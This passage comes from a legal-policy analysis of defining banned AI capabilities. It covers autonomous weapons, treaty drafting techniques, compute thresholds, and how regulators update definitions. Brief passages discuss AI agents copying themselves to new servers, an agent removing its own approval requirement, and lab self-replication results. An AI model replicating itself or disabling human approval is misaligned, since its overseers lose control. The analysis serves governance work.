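Many campaigners would rather define people's obligations than machines' capabilities. Human Rights Watch proposes a general duty to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Because the duty applies to conduct, drafters don't have to foresee every future weapon. The treaty it proposes would also ban systems that by their nature select and engage targets without such control, and those that use data such as weight, heat or sound to select people as targets.

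The phrase is attractive because almost every government accepts that humans need some role, but it is hard to decide how much control is meaningful. A commander might approve each shot, watch the attack and be able to stop it, or only set limits before launch. The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so how much control is needed depends on the context. *AI Guardrails Act*, a summary from Senator Slotkin's office, describes a US bill that would forbid the Department of Defense from using autonomous lethal weapons "without human involvement". According to the summary, humans should set the limits within which AI uses lethal force. An officer who only set those limits might count as involved under the bill, but under the December draft, setting a target's parameters doesn't stop a system from being autonomous.

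The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military one. The ICRC suggests that an operator has to do this before launching an autonomous weapon. But Sari argues that the duty applies to the particular object attacked, so nobody can complete it until the weapon has found that object. If Sari is right, a commander's approval before launch can't be the only human control when the weapon chooses among many possible targets.

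The United States has opposed a ban, arguing that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Its directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires a system that can't stay within its operators' limits to stop or request more input. Türkiye also denied that the UN report's references to control create new legal standards or require constant direct control.

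The December draft was more useful where it described control as limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system may make by itself. It also required that a system be unable to significantly change its mission without human intervention. A drone that may attack only radar installations, within ten square kilometres and for one hour, is under control that people can write down and check. Such limits narrow the disagreement but leave open whether a machine should ever decide to kill.

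The ICRC proposed stronger rules, including a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This is the Mine Ban Convention's test with "triggered" in place of "exploded". The ban would also cover weapons whose target profile represents people. It applies to systems "designed or used" this way, so a commander couldn't use an anti-vehicle system against people and argue that it was designed for vehicles. The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on objects only if the objects are military by nature, such as tanks. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

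### What states decided in 2026

The September meeting weakened the definition less than the duties attached to it. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, relayed the Washington Post's account of the last day, according to which American and Russian diplomats had removed requirements that systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that humans review targets identified by AI before a strike. The ICRC had called predictability and reliability essential. The United States was also revising its own directive and had not published the new version by late September.

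A day earlier, the chair had dropped a draft paragraph that, in its December version, told states to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. The chair explains in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. States probably find it easier to agree on a broad definition when fewer obligations depend on it.

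In November, the CCW's review conference had to decide what to do with the report. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a majority began the week supporting a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on the last night, the text was a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

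The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to one, but the CCW works by consensus. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward. That is hard to reconcile with the loss of the word "negotiate", although the group now has an agreed definition to work from, which it lacked a year ago.

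### How the techniques compare

A drafter choosing among these techniques would want to know whether an inspector can detect a breach by examining the object, whether a manufacturer can avoid the ban by redesigning it, and who decides doubtful cases.

| Technique | Visible in the object? | Survives redesign? | Who has to resolve doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the weapon off (mines) | Mostly, from the fuse | Fairly well, but sensitive anti-vehicle fuses remain disputed | The accuser |
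| Specific design (lasers) | Rarely, so the maker's documents matter more | Poorly, because a maker can claim another function | The accuser |
| Broad class with narrow exclusions (cluster munitions) | Mostly, by counting, weighing and opening the weapon | Well | The owner |
| Effects (environmental modification) | No, only from the damage | Well, since any technique counts | The accuser |
| Capability (autonomous weapons) | Partly, but software and the operators' plan also matter | Well | Unsettled, since no binding ban uses it yet |

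The laser protocol is the worst model for AI because its phrase "specifically designed" does not cover abilities that emerge from training without anyone aiming for them. The phrase "specially designed" in the export controls on hacking tools has the same gap.

The mine test is more promising if "designed" refers to what the mechanism does. A drafter could then ask what makes the system take the dangerous step, regardless of what the developer wanted. An AI agent that can copy itself to a new server only after a person enters a key it can't reach resembles a Claymore fired by hand, while one that can copy itself without human approval resembles a Claymore with a tripwire. The comparison is imperfect because a mine's fuse responds to a few physical events that an engineer can list, while an agent may respond to any instruction or web page it reads. An agent with access to its own settings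 might also remove the need for approval, whereas a Claymore can't change how it is triggered.

Effect tests don't require anyone to know how a model works, which is an advantage when even its developer doesn't fully know. They are suitable for deciding how severely to punish a company after an accident, but they come too late to prevent one, which is a serious failing if the danger is a system that people can't switch off.

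The wording "capable of" fits emergent abilities best because it applies whether or not anyone wanted the ability. But the UN's experience suggests that a definition this broad works better for deciding which systems are subject to graded duties than for banning them. If paragraph 25 made every system it covers illegal, navies would have to give up guns they have relied on for more than forty years, and they would not have agreed to it.

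A ban on a capability therefore needs a way to exempt harmless systems, and the cluster convention has the best one. A law could cover a broad class, such as agents that can launch working copies of themselves on other computers, and exclude those that meet every condition on a short list. The developer would have to show that its system qualified for the exclusion. This is fair when the developer has the best access to evidence and the harm could be irreversible, though it would be a heavy burden for a hobbyist. In a criminal case, prosecutors would usually still have to prove guilt, so placing the burden of proof on the developer would fit more easily into a licensing rule.

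The conditions would have to be ones that somebody can check, such as a fixed list of permitted servers or a limit on the number of copies, enforced by separate software. A condition such as "the model refuses 99% of dangerous requests" would repeat the mistake that governments nearly made with the M85, because a refusal rate measured in a laboratory can fall sharply when determined users try new methods. Drafters of an AI law also know less than the cluster munitions negotiators, who could test each condition against existing shells and bombs that they wanted to keep or ban. The drafters have to classify systems that don't exist yet, whose abilities even their developers will discover only after training.

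## Compute limits and other numerical stand-ins

Many drafters limit the computation used to train a model instead of the model's abilities, because a developer can calculate the computation beforehand but discovers the abilities only by training the model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that takes this approach. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, and a dangerous system may be impossible to contain afterwards.

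A numerical limit also gives developers the fair warning that a criminal ban requires. But the ban is meant to prohibit an ability, and the limit may stop matching that ability.

### Weight, range and payload

Weapons treaties have used such numbers since 1868. In the Saint Petersburg Declaration, published by the ICRC, states gave up using any projectile under 400 grams that explodes or carries inflammable material. They wanted to ban weapons that worsen the suffering of already disabled soldiers. An explosive rifle bullet does this, because an ordinary bullet would have disabled the soldier anyway. The declaration used weight to separate bullets from artillery shells, so nobody had to measure suffering. The limit fitted badly once aircraft carried small cannons, because their explosive shells can weigh little more than 100 grams. The signatories had reserved the right to reach a new understanding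 as weapons improved, but they never changed the number.

The 1987 INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its text, published by the Reagan Library, specifies how to measure range. A new ballistic missile's range is the longest distance it has flown in a test, while a new cruise missile's range is the distance it could cover in its standard design before running out of fuel. The ballistic missile rule is easier to check, but it gives states a reason to test their missiles over short distances. The cruise missile rule removes that reason, but other states have to estimate how far a missile could fly.

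A dispute over one Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, helped end the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American intelligence concluded that Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher. The treaty allowed such tests for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test looked lawful alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia replied that the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range, and displayed its canister. American officials stayed away because a canister on the ground can't show how far a missile flies. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Both sides knew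 what 500 kilometres meant, so a clearer number would not have settled the dispute.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of states that coordinate their export controls, guards better against this kind of evasion. Its members apply the greatest restraint to exports of rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) bases range on what the design can do with a full load of fuel, ignoring operational restrictions. A seller therefore can't get a missile under the threshold by promising that it will be flown only 250 kilometres. Governments also have to consider that a rocket can fly further with a lighter load.

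### Counting a model's training compute

A good approximation of a language model's training compute, in operations, is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

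DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues give. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵, about eighteen times the correct figure.

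An inspector could instead estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, an assumption that Scher and colleagues use elsewhere, the result is about 10²⁵ operations. That is three times the first estimate, and it would put the model at about the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) describe both a hardware-based and an architecture-based method. A criminal statute would have to specify which one prevails when their results differ.

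### The thresholds in use

| Text | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Above 10²³, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Counts as a general-purpose model |
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | Counts as a frontier model, with safety duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10²⁶ | Similar duties |
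| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | At least 10²⁵ | Temporary pause |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Above 10²² | Monitoring and prior approval |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Above 10²³ for further training of an existing model, or 10²⁴ for any training | Ban |

The EU's rules for these models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The consultation draft proposed a lower threshold of 10²², a tenth of the final 10²³, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that 10²³ is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. By the formula, that dataset would have about 17 trillion tokens.

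The EU's higher threshold, 10²⁵, creates a rebuttable presumption of systemic risk. A provider may argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model below it as risky. The threshold therefore determines who has to make the first argument, and mistakes in either direction can be corrected.

MIRI's ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Training at that level costs about a million dollars. A reader of MIRI's post explaining the numbers warned that politicians might reject a limit so far below the "frontier" thresholds in current laws. The reader also suspected that those thresholds were based more on political feasibility than on safety analysis. That criticism seems fair, but MIRI's number isn't derived from a known danger level either. MIRI calls its limit a gamble that 10²⁴ operations are too few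 to train a superintelligence.

### A treaty that presumes the aim

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can test this directly, which is also true of the similar wording in S. 5493. The treaty's definition of AI is also very broad, and Scher and colleagues worry that it might include spellcheckers. The numerical limits make this less of a problem because they exclude such small programs.

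The treaty connects the ability to the numerical limits through a presumption. AI development that breaks the treaty's training limits without explicit authorisation from its technical body "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The version published with a book by MIRI's leaders, on If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* page, has the same presumption but a different authorising body. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 kept the numbers, and Scher and colleagues kept the 10²² and 10²⁴ limits in a conference version published that July.

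Under the presumption, a state accusing another of pursuing superintelligence has to show only that the training exceeded a limit and that nobody had authorised it. Otherwise, it would need evidence of what the developers wanted, or of what an unfinished system would be able to do. Chip records and electricity use can be evidence that the training exceeded the limit, and the technical body would know whether anyone had authorised it.

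The treaty doesn't need the presumption to ban training above the limits, because a separate article already does that. The presumption matters more for enforcement. The draft lets states respond to credible evidence of an attempt to develop superintelligence with measures ranging from sanctions to, in an emergency, targeted military strikes. Strikes must be necessary and proportionate, but the presumption would already have settled that the other side was trying to develop superintelligence.

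"Shall be assumed" also leaves no obvious room for a defence. The EU's presumption explicitly lets a company argue that its model is an exception, but the draft treaty has no such provision. It is unclear, too, which limits count. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations is lawful only with a report, approved methods and permission from American and Chinese inspectors. If these conditions are also "limits", a hospital that forgot to report a training run in this range would be presumed to be building a superintelligence.

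A national criminal law could hardly copy this wording. In Sandstrom v. Montana (1979), the US Supreme Court reversed a homicide conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. The jurors might have taken this to mean that they had to find intent, or that the defendant had to disprove it. The European Court of Human Rights is more flexible. In Salabiaku v. France (1988), it accepted presumptions in criminal law that stay within reasonable limits and preserve the rights of the defence. A safer law would make unauthorised training above the limit an offence in itself, with a penalty that suits that act, and leave superintelligence out of the charge.

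### A harmless large model and a dangerous small one

Evo 2, the DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, is large but narrow. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so the formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Whatever biological risks it poses, it can't plan anything. Yet if a laboratory trained a similar model without permission after the treaty took effect, the treaty would presume that the laboratory was aiming at superintelligence.

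The laboratory could first ask the technical body for permission to train above the limit. The body may authorise this for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, although the United States and China could each veto it. Evo 2 also exceeds the 10²³ operations specified in the EU guidelines, but it generates DNA instead of language, images or video, so it fails their second condition. Adding an easily checked condition to a compute threshold excludes many narrow models without requiring anyone to apply for an exemption.

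Compute limits can also miss dangerous models, and this error is harder to fix. Suppose a criminal group downloads a strong open-weight model and uses 5 × 10²¹ operations to train it further for hacking. This is below every limit in the draft treaty, so the group doesn't have to report it and the presumption doesn't apply. The treaty's definition of superintelligence probably wouldn't cover the model either, because a model might be able to shut down hospitals but not destroy humanity. The treaty was written for the larger danger, but a law on hacking or weapons that borrowed its limits would miss this case.

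Both models in the first Fudan self-replication study, Llama3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, copied themselves in the laboratory. Training them took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁴ operations, estimated from the formula and their developers' figures for training data. Those totals are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and far below California's 10²⁶.

### How soon a fixed limit misses its target

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation every year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates that the computation needed falls about threefold a year, and Scher and colleagues use this estimate. MIRI adds that more recent data suggest a "much faster" trend. The table below shows how long a fixed limit would keep working at the threefold rate and at an illustrative tenfold rate.

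| Compute the dangerous ability needs today, relative to the limit | Time until it fits under the limit, at 3× a year | At 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1 year | 6 months |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2 years |

The draft treaty was envisioned as taking effect one to two years after it was written. At the threefold rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would by then match a 2025 model trained with three to nine times as many. DeepSeek-R1, which was close to the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. So the treaty might permit models as capable as R1 from its first day, although it was meant to keep new models below the 2025 frontier.

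These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not how well they hack or plan, and their uncertainty range is from slightly less than twofold to more than fivefold a year. Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average doesn't show. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A regulator who lowered the limit on a fixed schedule would act too late after a jump like that.

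A fixed compute threshold also becomes over-inclusive as companies spend more on training. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, in 2023, and about 30 models had passed that level by 2025, according to MIRI. A threshold meant for a few exceptional models can therefore cover many ordinary ones while missing efficient new ones.

Lowering the limit every year would work only for a while. At the threefold rate, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to 10²² in about four years. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, could do that much training in a week. Eventually regulators would have to monitor home computers, which MIRI considers undesirable and perhaps impossible. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods. This is consistent, but the limit then stays accurate only if governments also control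 what scientists may study.

### Ability gained outside the main training run

The thresholds work best for a model that learns nearly everything in one large training run, but developers increasingly add ability afterwards through post-training (further training of a finished model). California counts a developer's later fine-tuning towards the total. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute (Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the cutoff is 10²⁵, and removing the model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

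The draft treaty's limit of 10²³ for post-training is stricter, but it applies to each run. The definition doesn't state that successive runs on the same model count together, so a developer might split a large run into many small ones. Inspectors must approve runs above 10²², so they should notice an obvious series, but runs below 10²² need no approval. The definition could close this gap by counting all training on the same model toward the limit.

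Distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's output, is harder to count. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, to improve several smaller models. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them with a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. That is less than a tenth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold, although the smaller model learns from one that took thousands of times as much compute to train.

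The EU AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but this hardly changes the total. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so R1 would have needed about 3 × 10²⁰ operations to write all those examples. Counting the teacher's training would account for the source of the ability, but it would also cover every small model that learned from a few pages of a large model's text. New York's legislature tried a compromise in its 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. Distilling DeepSeek's smaller models would have cost far less.

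Finally, a model can perform better with more computation during use, for instance to reason for longer or to try many solutions and keep the best. Training thresholds exclude this computation. The missile regime's treatment of range and payload suggests a partial remedy, since a regulator could ask what a model can do with ample computation during use, however much the developer normally allows. But the regulator would then have to test the ability itself, which the threshold was meant to avoid.

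### A first filter, and the alternatives

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly don't claim that the thresholds measure danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend them as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, and advise against using compute alone to decide what a developer must do about the risks. Sara Hooker, however, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for the current thresholds to work.

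Hooker's objection is much stronger against a ban than against a filter. If a filter selects a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on tests, whereas under a ban the developer loses the model and may be prosecuted. A filter's threshold can also be set low, because wrongly selecting a model does little harm, and a low threshold takes longer to become useless. But a low threshold still misses a small model that someone has fine-tuned or distilled for a dangerous task, so it can't be the only way to select models for examination.

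Benchmark scores track the prohibited ability more closely than compute does, and they reflect gains from better training methods, distillation and extra computation when the model is used. Unlike a compute estimate, a score isn't available until the model exists. Developers can also tune a model to change its benchmark scores, as they can with uplift tests. The EU AI Act uses benchmarks as one of several grounds on which the Commission may designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, which seems a sensible use of them.

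A law could also apply to developers above a certain size or level of spending on AI research. California already limits its heaviest duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Accountants can check such figures, and a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting a training run or distilling a model. These thresholds suit duties that apply to a whole company, such as security or reporting on internal research, but regulators can't use them to tell whether a particular model is dangerous. A spending threshold would also miss a group that downloads a model and retrains it for a few thousand dollars.

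## Who decides, and how a definition is updated

Every definition leaves some doubtful cases, and a definition of a fast-changing technology also goes out of date. A ban on an AI capability therefore needs a procedure for deciding doubtful cases and updating the wording. In practice the procedure is part of the definition, because two regulators can apply the same words to the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Some treaties rely so heavily on procedure that they never define their central term.

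### Nuclear explosions without a definition

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. Its first article, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion, which matters little for a large blast. But weapons designers can also run a chain reaction that releases less energy than a few kilograms of TNT, and such experiments may still teach them something about a warhead.

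The nuclear powers disagreed about these small tests during the talks. The United States at first wanted to allow yields up to about two kilograms of TNT, while Russia wanted about ten tonnes. In August 1995 President Clinton proposed allowing no yield at all. According to the Arms Control Association, the negotiating record shows that the ban covers every nuclear explosion with a yield above zero. But the text of the ban does not state this threshold. Goldblat (1997) notes that negotiators agreed from the start to ban weapon tests in the atmosphere, in space, underwater and underground, although they had no definition of what they were banning.

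American negotiators had decided early that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. Any limit above zero would have allowed tests below it, and an exact description of the line between an experiment and an explosion might have revealed how weapons work. A list of permitted experiments would have meant bargaining over every item.

Leaving the term undefined also left room for useful research. Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997 with an article-by-article analysis by the State Department (U.S. Senate, *Senate Treaty Document 105-28*, 1997). Its section on the basic obligations, in FAS's *Article I*, concludes that laboratories may use lasers to produce small bursts of fusion energy, because a vessel contains the energy without being destroyed. It relies on an earlier understanding that such bursts don't involve a "nuclear explosive device"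 under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But that treaty doesn't define the phrase either, so the meaning of one undefined term depends on another.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to make nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". The longer phrase also covers a bomb that a state says is for digging canals. The treaty doesn't define when "manufacture" begins, for example whether it includes testing detonators and conventional explosives for a warhead before a state has any nuclear material. In 1968 William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told senators that facts showing that an activity was meant to acquire such a device would tend to show a breach, which is a sensible reading but isn't in the treaty's text.

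The lack of a definition of a nuclear explosion has also left room for dispute about what the test ban allows. American opponents of the treaty argue that Russia may read it as allowing tiny tests. In 2020 the State Department concluded that Russia had carried out experiments that produced a nuclear yield, which Russia denies. A definition would have limited the argument to what happened at the test site, though it wouldn't have helped anyone detect such experiments, because the treaty's monitoring network can't reliably pick up such small releases.

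Once the treaty is in force, a state that suspects a test can request an on-site inspection, which goes ahead if 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council vote for it.

Drafters of an AI treaty have less reason to leave the central term undefined than the nuclear test ban negotiators had. By 1996 the nuclear powers had conducted about two thousand tests, so they mostly agreed on what a test was and argued about the smallest ones. Governments have no such experience with superintelligence, and scientists who study autonomous replication already disagree about what counts as a copy.

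### How lawyers read an undefined term

When a treaty leaves a word undefined, states and courts turn to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Article 31 requires them to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and annexes, as well as agreements that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. Interpreters must also consider three other things:

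- later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means
- later practice that establishes such an agreement
- other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties

A term has a special meaning only if the parties intended one. Article 32 lets interpreters use the negotiating record to confirm their reading, or to find the meaning when Article 31 leaves it obscure or leads to an absurd result.

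The case for reading the test ban as a limit of zero is fairly strong. The word "any" favours zero, and so does the preamble's aim of constraining the improvement of nuclear weapons. The weak point is the ordinary meaning of "explosion", because few people would use that word for a release of energy that leaves the equipment intact, but the negotiating record supports zero.

A treaty that banned "autonomous replication" without defining it would do worse. The phrase is technical, so it hardly has an ordinary meaning. The parties might have intended a special meaning, but the record so far shows only that ministers in Seoul hoped for a definition to be proposed later.

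Parties can agree on a treaty's meaning after it is adopted, but a majority vote may not be enough. In Whaling in the Antarctic (2014), the International Court of Justice held that resolutions the International Whaling Commission had adopted without Japan's support were not a later agreement under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The ten states that lost the 85 to 10 vote under the Chemical Weapons Convention on what police may spray could raise the same objection. A drafter who wants majority decisions to bind every party should therefore write that power into the treaty.

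An undefined term would cause trouble much sooner if AI agents had to interpret treaties, because an agent might have to do so thousands of times before a court heard a single case. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. It considers having the agents apply the Vienna rules, or giving each treaty its own interpretive rules and a body to decide disputes.

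### The chemical lists and Novichok

The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon never needs updating because it depends on purpose and covers any toxic chemical. The convention also has three lists, called schedules, that do need updating. They mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics.

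Changing the main text of the convention is very hard. A single vote against a change at an amendment conference blocks it, and if nobody votes against it, every state that voted for it must still ratify it. Technical changes to the lists follow a simpler procedure. A member sends a proposal to the Director-General of the OPCW, who evaluates it, and the Executive Council makes a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects within 90 days, it is approved. If a member objects, the full conference of members decides, by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus. An approved change takes effect 180 days after members receive notice of it.

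Members first used this procedure to change the lists after the Novichok attack in Salisbury in March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents that October, and Russia made its own proposal. The Executive Council recommended the first proposal in January 2019. On 27 November 2019 the full conference adopted both by consensus, and the new entries took effect on 7 June 2020.

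The lists therefore did not cover Novichok until 27 months after the attack. Using it was still prohibited in the meantime, because the general definition already covered it. But it was not yet subject to routine oversight, which requires states to declare their Schedule 1 chemicals and hold no more than a tonne of them in total.

An AI treaty could divide its text in the same way, with a general prohibition in the main articles and a list of specific abilities and tests in an annex. If the annex became outdated, regulators would lose some inspections, but the prohibition would still apply. This works less well in criminal law, because a court may find the general prohibition too vague to support a conviction. Prosecutors might then have to rely on the annex alone, and any ability missing from it would be legal.

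### Bodies with the power to redefine

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's leaders, allows much faster changes. This draft superintelligence treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. When waiting would pose a security risk, the agency's Director-General could immediately change the compute limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council of fifteen states approved it. If the Council couldn't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting would decide. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to keep a new definition in force. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat but no veto.

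Fast updates are useful because one new training method can make a compute limit obsolete almost overnight. The chemical weapons treaty took twenty months to add an agent that people had already used to kill. But the power to redefine restricted research is very broad. *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It already defines restricted research to include better methods for creating frontier models, more efficient AI chips, and approaches to AI other than machine learning. The agency's research division could modify this definition "in response to changing conditions".

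Each member state would have to penalise people who do restricted research, so a scientist's work could become punishable on the day the Director-General acted. National agencies would have to inform researchers about the categories, but the articles on research set no waiting period before penalties apply. A drafter could easily add one, for example by letting the agency stop a project immediately but allowing punishment only for work that continues after a published notice.

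The draft also forbids publishing or teaching banned research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint" in American law. A prior restraint is an official order that stops speech before publication, and American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. The government would find the order even harder to defend if an international official had defined the banned research at short notice.

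*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that relies more on expert judgment than on amending a text. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee training above a compute threshold and could pause it if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes would largely decide, case by case, what "unacceptable" means. That is reasonable for a pause, which an institute can lift if it turns out to be wrong, but it would be a poor basis for a prison sentence. The institutes also answer to different governments, so the treaty would need a rule for what happens when one clears a model and another doesn't.

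The compute threshold would need updating as well. Scholefield and colleagues report that under one earlier proposal, states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review their limit. Heim and Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. Diplomats could probably manage a yearly review, but revisions every couple of months would need a standing technical body.

The European Union gives its executive a narrower power. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under authority granted by the legislature. The European Parliament and the Council (the member states' ministers) each have three months to object, which they can extend by another three, and either can revoke the Commission's authority. Under the EU's founding treaties, delegated acts can't change the essential parts of a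 law.

The European Commission can change the compute threshold that triggers duties under the EU AI Act, but it can't add to the Act's list of banned practices. It has to review the list every year, but only the elected Parliament and the ministers in the Council can change it, as they did for sexual deepfakes. This makes new bans slow, but it gives companies more warning and makes the bans harder to challenge.

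### What an American agency may redefine

In the United States, Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has rarely found that a statute fails this test, even when the agency's decisions determine who can be sent to prison. In Touby v. United States (1991), it upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General had to consider listed factors and publish a notice thirty days in advance, and the ban expired unless the government completed the ordinary procedure.

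Touby is a useful comparison for AI because makers of designer drugs were altering molecules faster than officials could list them. Congress could let a department add a newly discovered ability to a list of prohibited abilities for a year, after short notice and on stated grounds. The comparison is weaker for existing systems, since a drug seller can stop selling, but a developer may find that the newly listed ability is already in a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

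Congress would have more trouble accepting automatic updates from an international body. In NRDC v. EPA (2006), a federal appeals court refused to enforce as American law decisions that the parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals had made after the United States ratified it. The court refused partly because enforcing them would raise serious constitutional questions about delegating lawmaking abroad. Congress or a federal agency would probably have to act before a new definition from the International Superintelligence Agency could bind an American company.

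Agencies used to also be able to update a law by reinterpreting it. Under the Chevron doctrine of 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find an agency's reasoning persuasive. They must still respect a statute that expressly gives an agency discretion, for instance to define a term.

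Suppose S. 5493 became law and its new department announced that a model "greatly accelerates" AI research if it makes researchers 50% more productive. A judge could reject that figure and choose another reading if the statute didn't define the phrase. If the statute told the department to set the figure, the judge would mainly check that the department had stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. Express authority to set the figure would also help with criminal penalties, because the Supreme Court said even before Loper Bright that courts, not the government, interpret criminal laws.

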